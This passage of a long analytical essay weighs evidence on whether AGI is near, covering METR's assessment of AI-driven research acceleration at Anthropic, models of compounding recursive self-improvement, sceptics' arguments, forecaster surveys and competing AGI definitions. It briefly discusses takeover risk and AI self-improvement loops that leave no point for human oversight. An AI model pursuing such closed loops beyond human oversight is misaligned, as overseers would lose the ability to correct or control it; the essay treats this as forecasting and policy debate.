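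This does not show that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite coming out nearly three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss barely reflected the progress made between 2023 and 2025, so it could just as easily exaggerate the progress made in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the bend is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of text was small.

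The bend may also have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company could suddenly use all the ideas and computing power it had accumulated, and the line will flatten once it has caught up. gw treats this as the default hypothesis without insisting that it is true, which seems fair. Data from Anthropic could help test it. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published that company's loss curve, which also falls over time. Catching up at OpenAI could not explain a bend in Anthropic's curve, so the two companies' next few models should show whether gw is right.

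### Computing power and money

The argument also depends on the inputs continuing to grow. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. That is still very fast, but much slower than in 2023, when the computing power sold grew roughly sixfold.

Much of the money for chips comes from investors who look at revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that revenue at the frontier companies he tracked, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The overall rate rose because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, made up a growing share of the total. Todd thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it was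 the larger part of the industry.

The answer so far is mixed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. But quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Another year at 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by a little under five, which is extraordinary for a company of that size but only about half of Todd's tenfold. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

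Commitments on that scale make it reasonable to expect computing power to keep growing for a few more years, unless the revenue fails to arrive. This is a reason to expect capability to keep rising, but not to rise faster. If growth in computing power has slowed since 2023 while growth in capability has sped up, something else must explain the difference, and the obvious candidate is AI's contribution to its own development.

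### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. METR had a great deal of access by industry standards, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

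METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

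The result depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explained the lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later climb look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

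dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the chart and suggested that the scores jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as steeply as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay thinks that a jump followed by a moderately steeper line fits well. The distinction matters because building a bigger model is something a company can do without any help from AI. A slope of 1.63 would still be a large acceleration.

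METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other factors played a larger part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its broadest conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

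So the public has a chart that supports a speed-up of anywhere from slight to threefold, and a careful outside organisation's statement that the evidence it can't share also supports a speed-up. That is much stronger evidence than a company's claims about itself, but it still falls short of a result that others could reproduce.

Smaller studies give some independent support. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this unusually clean evidence, but the pilot covers one task with an easily measured result, and it compares two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

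Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had asked what it would mean for Anthropic's researchers to produce eight times as much code as before. Their research output would grow by less than that, because coding is only part of their job. If coding used to take half of their time, a standard economic formula puts the gain in total output at 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8 times. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may not be true of AI-written code.

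### Could the speed-up compound?

If AI doubles the pace of progress, and faster progress produces better AI, the better AI should speed up progress again. Ajeya Cotra makes this argument in detail in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted material. She first shows that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work far more than twice as fast.

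Capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must be contributing three, which means they are improving three times as fast as before. If methods had contributed two units to begin with, doubling the total from three to six would raise their contribution to five, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

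Finding better methods also takes two things, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, in a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

rate of improvement = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so Cotra's range of two to three becomes four to nine. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each later one takes more work. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about twelve times. Cotra's figure means that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. This is different from giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

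If AI keeps improving, that number should keep rising. A toy calculation, much simpler than Cotra's, shows why this alarms people. Suppose each step of progress, equal to a year's worth at the old pace, doubles the speed of research. The first step takes twelve months, the next takes six, then three, and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, however many steps there are. No real process behaves like this forever, but progress could go a very long way before something stopped it. If each step instead needs twice as much research as the one before, every step takes twelve months and progress doesn't accelerate. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder.

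Compute is one place where the argument could fail. Cotra's formula lets extra labour make up for scarce chips without limit, though with diminishing returns, so a hundred times the labour would still make research ten times faster. In practice, researchers with more ideas may have to wait for the same chips to test them. If labour can't replace experiments as well as the formula assumes, the speed-up will reach a limit. But that would make it harder to explain how AI has already doubled the pace at Anthropic, unless researchers have sped up by even more than ten times or METR's estimate is too high.

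A survey from earlier in the year gives some reason to question the tenfold figure. METR (2026) asked people how much more valuable AI tools had made their work. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR thought even these might be too high. The respondents didn't have Anthropic's best internal models, and the models have improved since. Still, ten is far above two, and the evidence for the difference is mostly a formula and the informal impressions of people at one company.

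Diminishing returns could also stop the compounding, though as far as anyone has reported, they haven't yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence that progress can keep accelerating, but a year of faster progress is a short time in which to notice that ideas are running out.

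The strongest reason for doubt is that AI remains bad at some parts of research.

In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once. It is much harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

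A weakness like this can limit the whole process even if it affects only a small part of the work. Suppose a fifth of a researcher's time goes on judgements that AI can't speed up. Then even if AI did everything else instantly, the researcher would work only five times faster. For the researcher to work ten times faster, these judgements could take up no more than a tenth of that time. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it found the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

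### What the short forecasts predict

People often quote the shortest forecasts as if they were all dates for AGI, but they are predictions of several different things.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. Whether it will compound is disputed. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without needing people, less than a year away, but he adds that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the companies could choose to stop.

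The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence. By 2027 in the scenario, according to Naam's summary, AI can complete tasks on its own that would take people years. The scenario describes one possible course of events, so its dates are not a forecast that the events will probably happen by then. According to Mowshowitz, the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic puts the real world several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

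Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He gave no date for AGI, but his warning implies that he thinks AI capable of taking over could plausibly exist by the end of 2029. The probability he has in mind may be well below 50%, since a risk can be high without being that likely.

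The companies' own predictions are narrower. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has doubled the pace of progress, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

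None of these is a forecast that AI will match a well-educated adult at most cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement requires an AI that is very good at AI research, but such an AI might still be unable to learn a bookkeeper's job by doing it. People who expect recursive self-improvement soon usually reply that an AI that could do the research would quickly find out how to fix its other weaknesses. They may be right, but this is a further prediction, and the trend lines measure only the abilities that researchers have found a way to test.

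## The case that AGI is neither here nor near

Several researchers rejected OpenAI's September announcement within days. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if GPT-6 Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Brockman had pointed to Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, praised the model's progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

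Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same outlet that AGI has no definition or measure stable enough for judging Astra. That is a good reason to call Brockman's claim unproven, but if she is right, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either.

These remarks don't tell us how soon AGI might come, since a later model may pass where Astra fails. To argue that AGI isn't near, sceptics need a reason to think something will delay it. They point to abilities that models lack, a long record of failed predictions, the weakness of trend lines as a guide, and how slowly powerful technologies have changed the world.

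### Abilities that models lack

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much text today's models need for training. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be smaller than a human brain and trained on far less text than a person reads, yet would learn and reason much better. That standard is above human level, so a system could fall well short of it and still be AGI.

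Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the problem with language models is the kind of data they are trained on. He calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as many bytes through the eyes as the largest language models of the time had in their training data. If that is the right comparison, children learn from an enormous amount of data, hardly any of it text. Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike those in their training.

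The claim that models lack original ideas has held up worst. Besides the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026, as the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Each of these seven famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. It is hard to see how anyone could solve such problems without new ideas.

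Goertzel could reply that people chose those problems, and that creativity also means asking a question nobody had thought to ask. Some evidence supports him. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them in November. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in September that his team's tests of AI agents on open-ended research had shown limits in creativity and judgement. But he chose not to base his argument on those limits because he thought developers might overcome them soon.

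The best models can now learn from little data within a single session, picking up unfamiliar games quickly. Walsh describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", and Astra did so well on it that Brockman declared the benchmark saturated. But models must first be trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Bach's complaint about training therefore still holds, though an employer who needs bookkeeping done may not care how much data the training took.

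The clearest gap is in learning continually from experience. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, even over a month of work on a company's accounts. The harness can keep notes, which help a good deal. This is like hiring a new temp every morning who reads what yesterday's temp wrote. Notes can record that a certain supplier always invoices late, but an experienced bookkeeper's feel for the accounts is much harder to write down.

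Better notes, longer sessions and frequent new models may make up for much of this. Even if they don't, a missing ability shows only that AGI isn't here by definitions that require that ability. Concluding that AGI is far off also requires a reason to think the ability will stay missing, and people have been wrong about that many times.

### Failed predictions

Sceptics also argue that people have often overestimated AI progress, which is a fair reason to doubt the latest claims. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road by the following year. Altman announced AGI in 2023 and took it back within hours, and Huang has now declared its arrival twice in one year.

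Radiology is still a good example for the sceptics. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in May 2026 that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. He also quoted François Chollet, who proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Chollet said that AI could not yet perform a single job from 2022 from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate". Rising employment counts against the forecast that hospitals will stop employing radiologists, but not against the forecast that AI will read scans well.

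For years, self-driving cars were the standard example of a technology that was always about to arrive. The example is weaker now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Musk got the date wrong, but people who concluded from his mistake that the technology was hopeless were also wrong.

The sceptics' predictions about capability have done no better. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. Williams recalls that in a forecasting tournament the same year, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. A few months later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve,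 or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened after one year.

A few striking misses can't establish anyone's overall accuracy, but people on both sides recognise that forecasts of AI technology have tended to be better than forecasts of its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have a radically different view of how AI will affect society, wrote in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that Kokotajlo's predictions about the technology had proved "eerily accurate". His predictions about its effects on society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded.

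The record gives good reason to doubt anyone who says that society will change by a certain date, but much weaker reason to doubt that the abilities will arrive. False announcements of AGI make the next announcement less trustworthy, but they are not evidence about the model itself, because a true announcement, if one ever comes, will also follow many false ones.

### Where a trend leads

A sceptic can accept that AI has improved very quickly and still deny that the improvement leads to AGI. Between 2015 and 2017, programs that play the board game Go went from beating a professional to far surpassing the world champion. Their ratings rose steeply, but extrapolating them would have predicted only better Go. Today's trend lines cover many more tasks, but still only ones that researchers can score.

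In his September note, Narayanan applied this thinking to an Anthropic chart of how much of its work the company was handing over to AI. The chart still showed no work at the highest level of automation. He argued that handing over a task is different from automating it, and that automating every task is different from automating the whole research process. Even a fully automated process might not speed up progress, and faster progress need not become recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. Reading the chart as a sign of superintelligence assumes all of these steps, and each needs its own evidence.

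He also described a "production-progress paradox". By most measures, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models may have similar ideas. If so, a laboratory could produce far more experiments and papers without learning much more, and it might not notice for years. He thinks it is too early to tell whether this will happen to companies that rely on AI for their research.

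Others doubt the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are reasons for caution, but they don't invalidate the public evidence.

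Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, argues that sceptics rely on bad extrapolation themselves by assuming that future AI will be like present AI, only somewhat better. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers could do only what programmers could write rules for, but neural networks then learned to do things nobody had written rules for. Next it became popular to think of AI as a cheap way to make predictions, but then programs began to write essays and draw pictures. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

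Erdil accepts that extrapolating trends works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. For tasks it can't do at all, he starts from the human brain, which proves that they are possible. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person lives through about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs passed that figure around 2023. Erdil concludes, and Bach agrees, that for most tasks developers have enough computing power and data but lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

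To estimate how long it might take to find such a method, Erdil considers how much computation the search could need. Evolution found one, and physical limits imply that it used less than 10⁴⁵ operations. People had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far, and he expected the total to grow a thousandfold, or by three powers of ten, by the end of the decade. If the answer is equally likely to lie at any power of ten in the remaining range, then, taking the upper figure of 10³⁰:

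chance of finding it by 2030 ≈ 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to 10% in case the whole approach is mistaken. He then says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse method by spending more on training and running the model.

The 10% deserves little weight because it depends on treating every power of ten as equally likely, which amounts to admitting that we have no idea. But the essay undermines the argument that AGI must be decades away because today's models lack particular abilities. It also gives no support to people who expect AGI in 2027 because of a steep trend, since Erdil warns against relying on the present rate of change for more than a few years ahead.

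### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out the most influential alternative to short timelines. "Normal" here means like electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human direction. This view doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. The essay presents it as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

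Their main claim is that AI's large economic and social effects are likely to take decades. Someone has to invent a method, others have to turn it into products, people have to adopt the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can only happen so fast, and a better model doesn't remove limits that lie outside the model. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they insisted in 2025 that this would hold even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They were puzzled when readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 came round to their view, and said that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone abandon it.

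"AI as Normal Technology" takes AI's capabilities more seriously than its critics sometimes suppose, but it does expect limits. It argues that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea, partly because human ability includes the tools people use, which now include AI. It predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, which makes them more useful than most claims in this debate.

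They think people can keep AI in check without first working out how to give it the right goals, and that controlling it this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan explained on the podcast *Hard Fork* that a system's power depends partly on the environment in which people deploy it, which "is something that we control" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). For example, an AI with no access to a company's bank account can't empty it, however clever the AI is.

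This is the weakest part of their case, because people control the environment only as long as they choose to, and a company whose competitors let agents make payments unsupervised will be tempted to do the same. The blogger oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because "people would like it to be true" (*AI is Not Normal Technology*).

Narayanan has since qualified the view but not abandoned it. In 2025 O'Reilly quoted him as saying that he and Kapoor didn't expect recursive self-improvement to break the usual pattern. At the time they also thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. In July 2026 he told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He still thought that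 no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

He has moved further on control. In a September 2026 note, he wrote that full recursive self-improvement is where the balance between people and AI "can break", because a closed loop would leave no point at which a person could oversee it. He considers such loops a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. The original essay said that keeping control of AI would need no drastic policy interventions. A law against closed loops might not count as drastic, but his position is more worried than it was. He was still making the general case in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

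This probably isn't an argument against AGI being near. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan said in Seoul. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets his comments as predicting gradual progress over a few decades to systems that could replace people in much of what they do, and objects that "normal" is the wrong word for that. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how quickly the world would change after AGI is built, so someone could accept everything they say about adoption and still expect a laboratory to build it in 2028.

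### Which doubts remain reasonable

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks some kinds of scepticism are no longer defensible. He would rule out calling current systems "stochastic parrots" (a 2021 phrase for programs that merely recombine text), denying abilities they plainly have, and confidently predicting that progress will soon stall. He also rejects the assumption that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy.

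He still doubts the combined prediction that AI will take over most AI research within a few years, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that it will transform the world very soon afterwards. Changes on that scale are extremely rare, so it is reasonable to demand very strong evidence before expecting one. But he thinks the best objections show, at most, that the changes will be slower, smaller or more uneven than believers expect. He knows of no decisive argument against the combined prediction, and concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers might be right.

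By this standard, the computer scientist Cal Newport goes too far in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* when he says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI", because nobody can be that sure. Williams concedes less than it may seem when he calls the believers "directionally correct". Narayanan and Kokotajlo both expect AI to become far more capable than it is now, and the disagreement over whether AGI is near is almost entirely about how fast that will happen.

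### What a panel of forecasters expected

The best-known survey on the question gives later dates than the companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from 20 April to 11 May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey used a demanding milestone, which required a commercially available AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The AI also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

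Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

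People who quote "2050" usually leave out the condition. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so without the condition the midpoint would fall in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of two different questions. The date also depends on the standard, since a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for decades, even if AI had long since matched a well-educated adult at most things.

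The panel finished before almost all of the autumn's evidence appeared, so its members hadn't seen GPT-6 Astra, the mathematical proofs or METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even while the survey was open, AI was progressing faster than they expected. Their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

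The panel would probably give earlier dates now, but nobody knows how much earlier. Its experts had already slightly raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer. Erdil's forecasts from after the autumn's results are one hint. In a debate with Kokotajlo, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published in late November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of the explosion above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027.

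## How the choice of definition changes the verdict

The forecasting panel's dates were late partly because its milestone was strict, and strictness matters just as much when people judge a model that already exists. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind September's announcements, gets a different verdict under each of four well-known definitions of AGI, and most of those verdicts are uncertain because nobody has run the tests that would settle them.

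| Definition | What it requires | What testers would have to measure | What they know about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Unaided work across the economy, compared with people's | Good scores on computing and science tasks, but no broad comparison with workers | Unproven |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | At least the median performance of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | A very broad set of tasks, each with scores from people who have the skill | No agreed set of tasks exists | Undecided |
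| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | At least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Ten abilities, with equal weights | No published score | Probably not met, because of long-term memory |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning new skills from little experience | New skills gained, relative to prior knowledge and experience | Very efficient at unfamiliar games, after an unknown amount of training | Strong evidence, but no pass mark |

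### Outperforming people at work

OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, would help to test Astra against the Charter. But EconoTimes's *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. The results it did report include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). These scores can't show that Astra outperforms people, because they don't include a human score on the same tasks.

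Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide what "most" means. Suppose desk jobs make up 45% of an economy's working hours but 60% of its wages. An AI that beat people at every desk job and could do nothing else would meet the Charter's definition if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to hours.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues raise two further objections to the Charter's wording. Some tasks that require intelligence have no clear economic value. The wording also seems to require companies to put the AI to work, so a law against AI accountants could delay AGI without making any AI less capable. They would count a system as AGI once it had shown that it could do the tasks, whether or not anyone used it.

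### Matching skilled adults

The DeepMind levels measure performance and generality separately. An "Emerging" AGI performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" AGIs perform at or above the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues think Competent best matches many older definitions, but they put the Charter's threshold at Exceptional. That seems too high, because an AI might only have to beat the typical worker in each job to outperform people at most work.

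Competent AGI is harder to reach than it sounds, because the comparison includes only adults who have the skill. The median adult in most countries can't translate Portuguese, but a Competent AGI would have to match the median person who can. It would also have to match the median bookkeeper at bookkeeping, the median chemist at chemistry, and so on across more skills than any one person has.

People who use the levels don't always keep to that comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates Competent AGI with "roughly median human-level intelligence", which sounds like the median of everyone and would be a far lower standard. Even so, the paper described the AI models of June 2026 as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Astra came out three months later, and whether it is general enough depends on how much generality the standard requires.

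Morris and colleagues deliberately leave that open, and they neither propose a benchmark nor list the tasks. They expect that an AGI would have to pass a very high percentage of them, though probably not all, since people have gaps too. They say that finding tasks people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. But without an agreed list, an argument over Astra could go on indefinitely, with sceptics finding tasks it fails and supporters dismissing each one as untypical.

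The levels also divide systems into only two kinds, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead grades generality in steps, one of which requires an agent to operate successfully across most human cognitive domains. Such steps would help to describe a system like Astra, which is clearly not narrow but may not be fully general.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), by the consultancy Forrester, finds that Astra meets a definition of AGI that the firm had published 13 months earlier. Forrester calls the result "competent AGI", which is the lowest of four stages in its own scheme, not DeepMind's level of the same name. Still, unlike OpenAI and Nvidia, Forrester published a definition first and then applied it.

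### Learning efficiently

Chollet's definition considers what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. High scores alone prove little on this view because developers can give a system skill by training it on enough data, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the argument.

The best evidence for Astra comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player must explore each game, work out how it behaves, identify a goal and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, and AGI Society reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

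That is impressive efficiency within a single session. But Chollet's measure also counts experience from before the session, and outsiders don't know how much training Astra had or how closely that training resembled the games. The measure has no pass mark either. The obvious choice is a person's efficiency, but using it requires deciding how much experience a person has had. If everything a child sees counts, as LeCun's comparison suggests, people have had an enormous amount of training too.

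### Older tests

A week after OpenAI released Astra, the AGI Society, which has its own AGI conference and journal, compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed over many decades. The tests include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain from its design. They also include Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose.

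For both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society lists only "Prior GPT evidence" in the column for Astra's results. It notes that researchers have not directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence either. These gaps aren't evidence against Astra, but they weaken any claim that the evidence has already settled the matter.

The comparison also shows why one AI should not be credited with another's work. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, which only helped to formalise and check it. A company that pooled the best results of all its models could appear to have AGI even if no single model met the definition.

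Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "G" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". He may be right, but psychologists have faced the same problem with people for over a century and have partly solved it by using many tests at once.

### The ten-ability score

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores on many different tests rise and fall together. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which face goes with which name, at the bottom. Almost all major IQ tests now follow the theory, explicitly or not.

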